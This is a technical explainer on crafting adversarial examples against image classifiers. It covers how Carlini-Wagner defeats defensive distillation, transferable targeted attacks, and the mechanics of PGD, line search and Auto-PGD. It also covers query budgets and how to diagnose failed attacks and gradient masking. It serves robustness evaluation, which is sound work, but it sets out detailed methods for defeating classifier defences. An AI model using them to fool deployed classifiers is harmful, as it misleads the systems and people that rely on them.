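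During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger to compensate for the division by T. The last step removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one with T = 100.

A class that would trail the leading class by 2 logits in the ordinary network might trail it by 200 in the distilled one. Its probability relative to the leading class is then e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient often rounds to zero too, and an attack that follows the gradient of cross-entropy then has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

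Using the gap between logits in the loss avoids the softmax, which keeps the gradient usable. When the confidence parameter κ is 0, the scale of the logits doesn't affect the distance at which the gap closes, but it does change the constant c that the attack needs. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image against defensively distilled networks. For random targets, the mean l2 distance rose from 1.76 on undistilled networks to 2.2 on distilled ones for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR.

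Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR, where distillation nearly doubled the distance, but a norm of 0.60 is only about three pixel levels per value when spread evenly. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05), whereas earlier work had reported that attacks became steadily less successful as the temperature rose.

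Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also made the older L-BFGS attack work again. It didn't do the same for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that networks trained at high temperatures have strong adversarial robustness. It finds that PGD's gradients on these networks are small and lack a clear direction. Small gradients also made distilled networks, an earlier high-temperature defence, look robust, so the newer networks need testing with attacks that optimise the logit gap and with adversarial examples made on other networks.

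### Testing a defence with confident examples

Carlini and Wagner say they use κ because of that second test. A defence that only hides the gradient can't stop adversarial examples that an attacker makes on an undefended network and then transfers to the defended one. They argue that a robust defence must therefore also prevent such transfer.

Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them with κ between 0 and 40. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled with T = 100, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. The attacker sets κ on the undefended network, so the distilled network's inflated logits don't affect this test.

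*An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the distillation test with 9,000 adversarial examples for each value of κ. Its own l2 attack transferred best at κ = 50, where nearly 98% of examples with random targets fooled the distilled network. Success fell at higher values because it was hard to give the target class such a large lead even on the undefended network.

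The linear example suggests why a wider lead helps. Suppose a second network has the same gap of 10 and the same gradient norm of 10, but its gradient is at 60° to the attacked network's. A perturbation along the attacked network's gradient then lowers the second network's gap half as fast. At κ = 0 the perturbation has norm 1 and leaves the second network with a gap of 5. At κ = 10 the norm is 2 and the gap closes. At κ = 20 the norm is 3 and the target leads by 5 on the second network.

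If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, the attacker needs κ = 90. Demontis and colleagues found in experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware that the alignment of the two networks' gradients affects transfer.

### Is it the confidence or the size?

Raising κ both widens the lead and enlarges the perturbation, so the MNIST experiments can't separate the two effects. *TREND* (2020) also found that Carlini-Wagner examples made with κ = 0 transferred poorly, and that a higher κ improved transfer but increased the distance from the original images.

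The size of the perturbation probably explains much of the effect, at least for untargeted attacks. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, the correlation between a perturbation's l2 norm and the rate at which commercial classifiers made errors was above 0.8. The researchers also tried random noise that changed every value by 0.1 up or down, drawing new noise until it fooled their own network. The noisy images caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google's service and 16.5% on Amazon's. By contrast, raising κ from 60 to 200 didn't improve Carlini-Wagner's transfer to Amazon's service.

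The same work found that the difference in probabilities was a much better predictor of transfer than the difference in logits. But this comparison pooled examples from several attacks and networks, with perturbations of different sizes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either.

A better test holds the budget fixed and changes only the loss. Researchers studying targeted transfer on ImageNet do this, usually with an l∞ budget that lets each pixel value change by at most 16/255. For a 224 × 224 image, this allows a perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 24, far above the Carlini-Wagner attack's mean of 0.96 for random targets.

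Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the target's lead during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, whose gradient fades once the classifier is confident in the target, the lead rose quickly and then levelled off at around 10. The "logit loss", which maximises the target's logit without limit, kept widening the lead, and its examples transferred much better to VGG-16, an older network with a different design. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also kept the lead growing, and with a constant of 20 it grew almost as it did under the logit loss.

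*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared such losses on 1,000 images with random target classes. Its "margin" loss divides the logits by the current difference between the two largest, then applies cross-entropy. The table gives the share of images that the second network assigned to the attacker's target class.

| Network attacked → network tested | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Margin loss |
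|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

With the maximum perturbation size held fixed, losses that keep widening the target class's lead usually transfer better, so confidence matters separately from that limit. But the choice of networks matters more. The logit loss doubles an already good transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but hardly helps from Inception v3 to ResNet-50. Replacing the attacked ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) raised the logit loss's transfer rate to Inception v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) likewise treats the training of the attacked network as the central variable in transfer.

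More recent methods improve transfer by changing the images used during optimisation. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) directs the attack at many small regions of the image as well as the whole. This raised the average transfer rate with the logit loss by 28.8%, to 49.7%. With VGG-16 as the attacked network, the average rate with cross-entropy rose from 0.2% to 10.2%.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, benchmarked many of these methods by attacking ResNet-50 for 300 iterations and testing the resulting images on other networks. The logit loss succeeded on 22.8% of images on VGG-16 and 2.4% on a vision transformer, whose design differs more from ResNet-50's. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes the network's internal features for the attacked image with those of unaltered images, reached 54.2% and 21.6%. Po+Trip, another loss designed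 for targeted transfer, succeeded on every image on ResNet-50 but on only 5.0% on VGG-16.

The 22.8% is far below the 61.9% that Zeng and colleagues report for the same loss and pair of architectures. They combined every loss with momentum and random transformations of the image, which may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also warn that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, so two experiments on "ResNet-50" may use different weights.

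Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on a network's internal features consistently transfer better than attacks on its logits. Their results support this only for Clean Feature Mixup. Another feature-based method, which fine-tunes finished adversarial examples, reached the target class on 11.5% of images on VGG-16, half the rate of the logit loss. No loss or feature-based method in this comparison reached the target class on more than 0.2% of images when the examples were transferred to an adversarially trained network.

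## How does projected gradient descent work, and what does line search add?

The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises distance, so the attacker learns the size of the perturbation only at the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the lowest loss within it. This removes the trade-off constant c, but the attacker must choose how far to move the image in each iteration. Line search sets this distance by testing several candidates, which requires extra forward passes.

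### One iteration

For a target class t, the attack starts at δ = 0, or at a random perturbation within the budget, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss L(x + δ, t) and its gradient g with respect to the image.
2. Move a distance α against the gradient: replace δ with δ − α · g/‖g‖₂.
3. If ‖δ‖₂ now exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. This puts δ on the surface of the ball of radius ε.
4. Clip every value of x + δ to between 0 and 1.

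Step 2 divides the gradient by its norm, so α is roughly the distance the image moves per iteration, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes. An attack that uses the raw gradient moves the image by α‖g‖₂, which is 0.8 for α = 0.1 and the gradient norm of 8 from the race-car example. Multiplying the network's logits by ten would increase that distance to 8. Raw cross-entropy gradients also shrink once the classifier is confident in the target, while normalised steps keep their length unless the gradient has rounded to zero.

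The step direction depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. Demontis and colleagues derive it by treating the loss as linear. Under an l2 limit, the best direction is the gradient itself. Under an l∞ limit, every value changes by the same amount, so only the gradient's signs matter. Under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the value with the largest derivative.

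Papers also differ in what they call PGD. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives a formula with normalised steps and clipping but no rescaling, and uses ε for the step length. Ten iterations with "ε = 0.1" can therefore produce a perturbation of norm 1.

Most versions keep the step size α constant. *DRIFT* (2025) uses ε = 1 and 40 steps of ε/10. These steps add up to four times the radius of the ball, so the image can reach the surface and still have iterations left to move along it.

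Much shorter steps can severely weaken the attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested PGD with an l∞ budget on tabular security data and found it weaker than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of length ε. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, a third of the 0.3 budget. PGD was stronger than the single-step attack at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper recommends a step of ε divided by the number of steps, but this is the smallest step that can reach the edge of the budget, and it does so only if every step points the same way.

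A constant step can also be too long. A normalised step doesn't shorten as the image approaches a minimum inside the ball, so the image keeps jumping across it. This doesn't happen at a minimum on the surface, where the step points straight outwards and the rescaling cancels it. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that fixed-step attacks with an l∞ budget often return to exactly the same image as before and then repeat the same steps.

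### Fitting the perturbation into the ball and the box

Step 3 of the iteration rescales the perturbation to fit the l2 budget, and step 4 clips the pixels to the valid range [0, 1], which can leave part of the budget unused. Take an image with two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), a budget of ε = 0.3, and a proposed perturbation of (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5. Rescaling multiplies the perturbation by 0.6 and gives (0.18, 0.24). The first pixel value would then be 1.08, so clipping reduces its change to 0.10. The resulting perturbation, (0.10, 0.24), has a norm of only 0.26.

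Clipping first and then rescaling uses the whole budget, but the rescaling shrinks the first value's change to 0.073, although 0.10 was allowed. The exact projection is the permitted perturbation closest to the proposed one. It keeps the first change at its limit and uses the rest of the budget on the second, which can be √(0.3² − 0.1²) ≈ 0.283. The table's last column assumes a linear logit gap that falls fastest in the proposed direction, by 10 logits per unit of distance.

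| Method | Perturbation | Norm | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.10, 0.24) | 0.26 | 2.52 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.073, 0.291) | 0.30 | 2.76 |
| Exact projection | (0.10, 0.283) | 0.30 | 2.86 |

Liang, Liang and colleagues prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that both orders always give a permitted image, but that neither gives the exact projection in general. In their experience, clipping first comes much closer, and AutoAttack's version of PGD clips first.

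The exact projection isn't hard to compute. If the proposed perturbation is still too large after clipping, the closest permitted one is the proposal multiplied by a factor η and then clipped, where η is chosen so that the norm after clipping is exactly ε. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find η without trial and error, though their aim was to scale random noise to its full budget.

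Each value's squared change grows in proportion to η² until the value reaches its bound, then stays constant. The squared norm plotted against η² is therefore a series of straight segments. The algorithm sorts the values by when they reach their bounds and finds the segment that passes through ε². In the example, the first value reaches its bound at η = 1/3. After that, the squared norm is 0.01 + 0.16η², which equals ε² = 0.09 at η ≈ 0.707.

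For l1 budgets, *Mind the box* (2021) found that exact projection improved the loss and the success of almost every attack tested. The benefit is probably smaller for l2 attacks on ordinary photographs, where a small budget pushes few pixel values past 0 or 1. Exact projection should matter more for pictures with large white or black areas.

### Which loss should the attack follow?

The gradient of targeted cross-entropy is a weighted combination of the logits' gradients:

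p₁∇z₁ + … + p₁₀₀₀∇z₁₀₀₀ − ∇z_t

The cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class's logit by that class's probability. With logits of 14 for race car, 11 for sports car and 2 for tiger, race car has a probability of about 95% and sports car about 5%, so with normalised steps, attacks on cross-entropy and on the logit gap start out nearly identical. They diverge when several rivals have similar logits, because the cross-entropy attack lowers all of them while the logit-gap attack lowers only whichever is highest.

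An attack that lowers only the highest rival's logit can alternate between rivals. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows an attack on a CIFAR-10 image in which two classes alternated as the most probable for 40 iterations. Lowering one rival's logit raised the other's, and the target never overtook them. Against one adversarially trained network, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images, at one or more of the budgets tested.

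Their remedy is a loss designed for targeted attacks, the Minimal Difference loss. Leaving out a tiny constant for ties, it is

sum over all i of max(zᵢ − z_t, 0)

In the race-car example, the loss is 12 + 9 = 21, and a gradient step lowers the scores for race car and sports car together. Classes already scoring below tiger add nothing to the loss. Once tiger has the highest score, the loss is zero, so it suits an attacker who wants as many successes as possible but not one who wants the classifier to be confident in its error.

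Lin and colleagues tested the new loss in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With this loss, Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples on average than with the older losses, depending on the dataset and network. Lin and colleagues also propose an attack that replaces projection with a penalty for leaving the permitted region. That attack found another 0.3% to 1.3%, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

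These experiments all used l∞ budgets, and the choice of loss seems to matter less for l2. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared cross-entropy, the logit gap and their own "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), which divides a difference between logits by the spread among the largest ones, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. They describe the differences between the losses as marginal for networks trained to resist l2 attacks.

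Auto-PGD's ImageNet results with an l2 budget of 3 suggest that the choice of target matters more. The network, trained to resist such attacks, classified 55.3% of unaltered images correctly. Untargeted Auto-PGD reduced this to 31.5% with cross-entropy and only to 30.9% with DLR, even with five restarts. Aiming DLR at nine target classes in turn reduced it to 28.3%.

The numerator of the targeted DLR loss compares the target only with the true class, so tiger could score higher than race car but still lower than sports car. This doesn't affect such tests, but an attacker who needs the label "tiger" should use the logit gap, cross-entropy or the Minimal Difference loss.

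### Choosing the step size by bisection

Demontis and colleagues replace the constant α with a distance η that they choose anew in every iteration. They look for the η that gives the best value of the objective after they move the image that far along the gradient and project it onto the permitted region. They search by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval of possible values, and test at most 20 values. The attack stops when an iteration changes the objective by no more than a small tolerance, or after 1,000 iterations. In their experiments, it typically took about a hundred iterations.

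SecML, the library behind the race-car example, includes this attack with the logit gap as its loss. Biggio, in *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls*, implements each iteration as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its norm. If the norm is below 10⁻²⁰, leave the image as it is.
2. Set the gradient to zero for every pixel value that is already at a bound and would move past it.
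3. Take a provisional step of length η, by default 0.001. If the result is inside the ball and the box, search along the gradient direction. Otherwise, project the result onto the constraint it violates, and search along the straight line from the current image towards the projected point.
4. Move to the best point the line search finds.
5. Stop if the loss has changed by less than 0.0001.

Here η is the resolution of the search, and the distances it tests are multiples of η. Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.line_search.c_line_search_bisect* first doubles the distance until the loss starts to rise or the image leaves the permitted region. It then searches between the last two distances by bisection. To check whether the loss is still falling at a point, the code evaluates the loss there and again a tenth of η farther along.

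Suppose η = 0.01 and the loss along the line falls until a distance of 0.374, then rises. After a first evaluation at 0.01, the code tries 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. At 0.64 the loss is rising, so the minimum must lie between 0.32 and 0.64. The bisection tries 0.48, 0.40, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.37, and the image moves by 0.37. The search uses 11 trials in total. The default limit is 20, as in Demontis and colleagues' experiments, but SecML's optimizer raises it to 50.

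Zeroing the gradient at the bounds helps the attack use its whole budget. In the two-value example, suppose the loss is linear and falls fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first search stops when the first pixel value reaches 1, at a perturbation of about (0.10, 0.133). The code then removes that value from the gradient, and the second value continues to 0.283. The attack ends at the exact projection without computing it. But with 150,528 values, the search stops for every value as soon as one reaches its bound, so a bright photograph may need many short iterations.

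The code also differs from the published algorithm at the edge of the ball. The algorithm projects every trial, so a trial can travel far along the curved surface. The code projects only the provisional step and then searches along a straight line, which leaves the ball just beyond the projected point. Apart from any tolerance in the distance check, the image can therefore move at most η per iteration, and η acts as a fixed step size there. At the default of 0.001, the image would need about 1,000 iterations to travel a distance of 1 along the surface. A very small η can also change the loss so little that the attack stops early.

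### What do the extra forward passes buy?

According to Biggio, Demontis and Melis, who wrote SecML's attack class, the line search is meant to save gradient computations and speed up the attack. In the example above, finding the distance of 0.37 took 23 forward passes, one for the first evaluation and two for each of the 11 trials. Computing the gradient takes at least one more forward pass and a backward pass. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one query, so the iteration takes at least 25 queries. A fixed-step attack could run 12 iterations with 25 queries, computing a new gradient in each.

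Line search saves the most computation when a gradient takes much more work to compute than a loss evaluation. For a neural network, a backward pass to the image takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so line search saves little. It saves much more when the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, which takes at least one evaluation per value. Line search also helps when a good step size is unknown, because ten doublings raise the step size from 0.001 to above 1. If the loss is nearly linear, a single search can move the image most of the way to the edge of the allowed region.

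Line search can choose a poor step on a rough loss surface. Bisection relies on the loss falling to a single minimum and then rising. If the loss has a small bump close to the starting point, the doubling stops there and never reaches the lower values beyond it. A fixed-step attack would step over the bump because it doesn't check whether each step lowers the loss. Demontis and colleagues use a diagram to illustrate a related problem, in which the irregular loss of a complex model traps an attack in a local optimum that can fail even on the same kind of classifier trained on different data.

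The alternation that Lin and colleagues describe could end a line-search attack. Suppose race car and sports car have equal logits, and the gradient that lowers race car raises sports car relative to tiger. Every step in that direction then increases the logit gap. The line search finds no improvement and returns the old image, so the loss stays the same and the stopping rule ends the attack. Another direction may lower both logits, but the gradient of only one of them doesn't reveal it.

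*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses both momentum and a line search within a preset range. Momentum, which SecML's optimizer lacks, can carry an attack past some poor local optima.

### Starting from a second image

To give the attack another chance to succeed, Demontis and colleagues also start it from a randomly chosen sample of the opposite class, projected onto the permitted region. In a targeted attack, SecML instead uses the sample in a user-supplied dataset that has the smallest logit gap to the target. For the race car, this would be the photograph the network most clearly classifies as a tiger.

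SecML projects that photograph onto the ball around the race car and runs the attack again from there only if the projected image has a lower loss than the result of the first run. This condition is hard to meet on ImageNet. If the two photographs are 100 apart and ε is 1, the projected image is 99% race car and 1% tiger, and its loss would have to be lower than that of a perturbation the attack has already optimised. The second start is more likely to help with small images and large budgets, such as the MNIST digits that Demontis and colleagues attacked with l2 budgets of up to 5.

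### Auto-PGD's step schedule

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD checks its progress at set points and adjusts the step size using losses the attack computes anyway, so it needs no extra forward passes. The first step has length 2ε, the diameter of the ball, so the image can cross the whole permitted region in one step. Each later update adds 75% of the new projected step to 25% of the previous move and projects the result again.

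With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss improved in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since.

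After halving the step, the attack returns to the best image found so far. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the final step length is ε/128. The attack explores during the long early phase, then refines the best result with shorter steps. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes after 220, so a larger budget gives the attack more time to explore. The number of iterations is the only setting the user has to choose.

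Auto-PGD is still a standard tool. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes using it, as part of AutoAttack, to evaluate its own defence. Other attacks have borrowed its step-size schedule. For example, *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps the initial step of 2ε and the halving rules but chooses its search directions differently.

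Auto-PGD is modestly better than PGD with a good fixed step. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. With the logit gap as the loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 37 networks. But the version that was most often the strongest of the six, which used momentum and a step of ε/4, was close behind. It left 50.4% of images correctly classified on average, compared with 49.5% for Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD also gave the best result most often for l2 attacks.

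Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is stronger, reporting that it often performs about the same as fixed-step PGD or worse under an l∞ budget. With differences of one percentage point, both findings could be true. Auto-PGD's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need its step size tuned for each network, since a badly chosen fixed step can weaken the attack by far more than one point.

Liang and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with a general-purpose optimiser that uses a rigorous line search and estimates the curvature of the loss. The optimiser also combines gradients from several recent points, which helps where the loss has kinks. They tested both attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with an l2 budget of 4.7. With cross-entropy as the loss, both left about 42.5% of images correctly classified. With the logit gap, the line-search method was slightly stronger, leaving 43.5% correctly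 classified against 44.1% for Auto-PGD. It was also about ten times slower, but it measures how close each solution is to a local optimum, so the user can tell whether more iterations might help.

Even this line search can fail. When Liang and colleagues used the optimiser to search for the smallest l∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, a line-search failure ended the run after about 25 iterations with a poor result. The distance was numerically tiny compared with the constraints, and multiplying it by a constant solved the problem.

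### Three searches that are easy to confuse

Papers use "line search" and "binary search" for searches over different quantities, and the cost of one trial differs greatly between them.

| Quantity searched | What one trial involves | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | One or two forward passes along a fixed direction | The next image in a single attack |
| Trade-off constant c | A complete optimisation run | The Carlini-Wagner constant that gives the smallest successful perturbation |
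| Budget ε | A complete attack, or one forward pass if the direction is fixed | The smallest budget at which the attack succeeds |

*D-square-B* (2020) uses binary search to find one step size for the whole attack, rather than searching within each iteration. Each trial runs the optimisation for a given number of steps.

The budget and the step size are especially easy to confuse in single-step attacks, where they are the same number. *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the fast gradient sign method as seeking the minimum "step size ε" that makes an image adversarial, which is the smallest perturbation in a fixed direction. The line search in PGD instead seeks the lowest loss, so it may choose a much longer step than misclassification requires.

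## How many iterations are enough, and how can a failed attack be recognised?

No single number of iterations is enough for every attack, partly because some iterations take much more computation than others. A fixed PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, while a step with line search can take dozens of forward passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compared about 100 attack implementations, therefore limited queries instead of iterations. Its limit of 2,000 queries, counting both forward and backward passes, matches the "1,000 steps" common in the literature.

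### Counting queries

The total number of queries for one image is the queries per iteration times the iterations per run times the number of runs. Each random restart and each value of the trade-off constant c requires a new run.

| Attack | Calculation | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 fixed steps | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 |
| PGD, 50 steps, up to 20 line-search trials each | 50 × 22, or 50 × 43 | up to 1,100, or 2,150 |
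| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, 1,000 steps each | 9 × 1,000 × 2 | 18,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 20 × 10,000 × 2 | 400,000 |

The total number of queries for the line-search attack depends on the code. With one forward pass per trial, an iteration takes at most 22 queries, two of them for the gradient. SecML's extra loss evaluations raise this maximum to 43. If the search instead runs to the SecML optimiser's own limit of 50 trials per iteration, the 50 iterations in the race-car example could take up to 5,150 queries.

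Some of the computation an attack uses is easy to overlook. Cinà and colleagues found a Carlini-Wagner implementation that computes the gradients of the two logits in the gap separately, which takes two backward passes per iteration. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts Auto-PGD from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. At the same query limit, the extra restarts left too few queries to find small perturbations. With l1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 90.9% to 26%, where 100% means matching the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image.

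The number of queries doesn't predict running time exactly. In the l2 test on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD made about a quarter fewer queries than the attack by Rony and colleagues but took 709 seconds, while theirs took 278.

### How far can the image travel?

The step size and the number of steps together limit how far an attack can move the image. In the race-car example, the boundary was 1.5 away. An attack with 100 steps of 0.01 can move the image at most 1, so it fails even if every gradient points the right way.

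*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) sets the step size to 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With this common type of rule, the step lengths always add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε-wide permitted region however many steps are used. For ε = 2 and 100 steps, the step size is 0.05 and the total is 5.

The image moves by the sum of the step lengths only if all steps point the same way. If each step were perpendicular to all the earlier ones, 100 steps of 0.05 would move it by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, rather than 5. Real attacks fall in between, which is a reason to allow more than the minimum number of steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4, a total of 5ε, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. But that was with a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale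 images of clothing.

Carlini-Wagner can more easily move far enough from the original image. Adam's first step changes each tanh variable by about the learning rate, 0.01, which changes a mid-grey pixel value by 0.005. A change of that size across 150,528 values already has an l2 norm of about 1.9. Many of the later iterations probably shrink the perturbation.

### Evidence on convergence

Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. They don't define the optimum, but it is presumably the result after 10,000 iterations, the number they ran. For most images, then, the last 9,000 iterations improved the result by only about 5%. The 92% figure comes from their comparison of loss functions on small images, so it may not hold for ImageNet. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, found solutions as good as Adam's but converged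 much more slowly.

Khan and colleagues run Carlini-Wagner for 1,000 iterations at each of nine values of c, but PGD for only 20 or 40 steps. Their Carlini-Wagner distances were not very repeatable. Between two runs on a small subset of ImageNet, the mean rose from 0.36 to 0.46 for one undefended model and from 0.32 to 0.40 for another. They attribute part of this to the attack. The gain they report for their defence on the same dataset, from 0.387 to 0.414, is smaller than either of those increases.

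Twenty steps can be far too few for PGD. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. It reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attack with an l∞ budget of 16/255, a twentyfold improvement over the previous best result. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 substantially lowered the accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack reached its target on 98.6% of images. The defence's inventors acknowledged the result but said their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

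*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also varied the step size and the number of restarts. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were targeted, and those on MNIST were untargeted.

| Network | Default PGD | More and longer steps | The same with restarts |
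|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, and logit pairing lost nearly all their apparent robustness, while adversarial training kept most of its robustness. The default attack ranked the robustness of the two Tiny ImageNet networks in the wrong order. The strongest attack on MNIST used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts, or 4 million queries per image.

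A sensible way to choose the number of iterations is therefore to keep doubling it, and to try other step sizes and a few restarts, until the result stops changing. A stable result can still be wrong if the attack gets stuck in the same way each time.

### Reading the loss curve

Many failures can be recognised by plotting the logit gap, the target's probability and the perturbation's norm after each iteration. The probability alone can be misleading because it barely changes while the target is far behind or far ahead. If only one rival class matters, narrowing the logit gap from 12 to 4 raises the target's probability from 0.0006% to just 1.8%.

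**Still falling.** If the gap is still falling at the end, the attack needs more or longer steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn this into a number. They track the lowest loss so far and divide its fall over the last 10 iterations by its fall over the whole run:

D = (lowest loss 10 iterations before the end − lowest loss at the end) / (total fall)

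They treat the attack as unfinished if D is 1% or more. Suppose the gap falls from 12 to −4 over 100 iterations and had reached −3.5 after 90. The last 10 iterations then account for 0.5 of the total fall of 16, so D is 0.5/16 ≈ 3% and the attack should continue.

A window of 10 iterations doesn't suit every run. In a run of 10 iterations, the window covers the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the loss has fallen at all. In a run of 2,000 iterations with a steady fall, D is 0.5%, so the attack counts as finished even though the loss is still falling as fast as at the start. A window of a tenth of the run, with a correspondingly higher threshold, would avoid both problems.

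A curve that oscillates usually means the steps are too long, two classes are alternating as the highest-scoring rival to the target, or the network is random. Running the same image through the network twice shows whether it is random. If it isn't, and the jumps shrink with a smaller step size, the steps were too long. If two rivals keep changing places, the Minimal Difference loss may help. With Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, some oscillation is normal, so it is more useful to track the smallest successful distance so far.

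If the loss is flat from the start, the first thing to check is the size of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow. If it is tiny and the attack doesn't normalise its steps, the image barely changes. If it is of ordinary size, the line search may have found no improvement in that direction.

A curve that falls and then levels off above zero is harder to interpret. If the norm has reached ε, the budget may be too small. Rerunning the attack with a larger ε helps distinguish a small budget from a stuck attack.

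Loss curves averaged over many images are less useful for diagnosis. Durgule reports that two networks had similar average curves under attacks with ε = 0.1, although one kept 68% of images correct and the other only 8% under attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies were 75% and 73%, so similar curves are to be expected.

### Returning the last image instead of the best

PGD can find an adversarial example and then lose it, because a fixed step may raise the loss again. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when only an earlier one was adversarial. In one evaluation they repeated, this happened on 33% of the images.

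The remedy is to save the best image found during the run. For a fixed budget, the best image is the one with the lowest loss among those the network assigns to the target. For a minimum-norm attack, it is the closest such image to the original, which Carlini's code already saves. Cinà and colleagues wrap the network in code that records every query, so they can recover the best image without changing the attack's code. A line search that accepts only improvements largely avoids the problem.

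AutoAttack has a related fault. According to Pintor and colleagues, it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This doesn't affect an ordinary test, but someone who wants to try the images on another network gets unaltered photographs wherever the attack failed.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient is of little or no use for finding nearby adversarial examples, even though they exist. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a defence, is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Each failed attack therefore counts as a success for the defence, even if an adversarial example exists.

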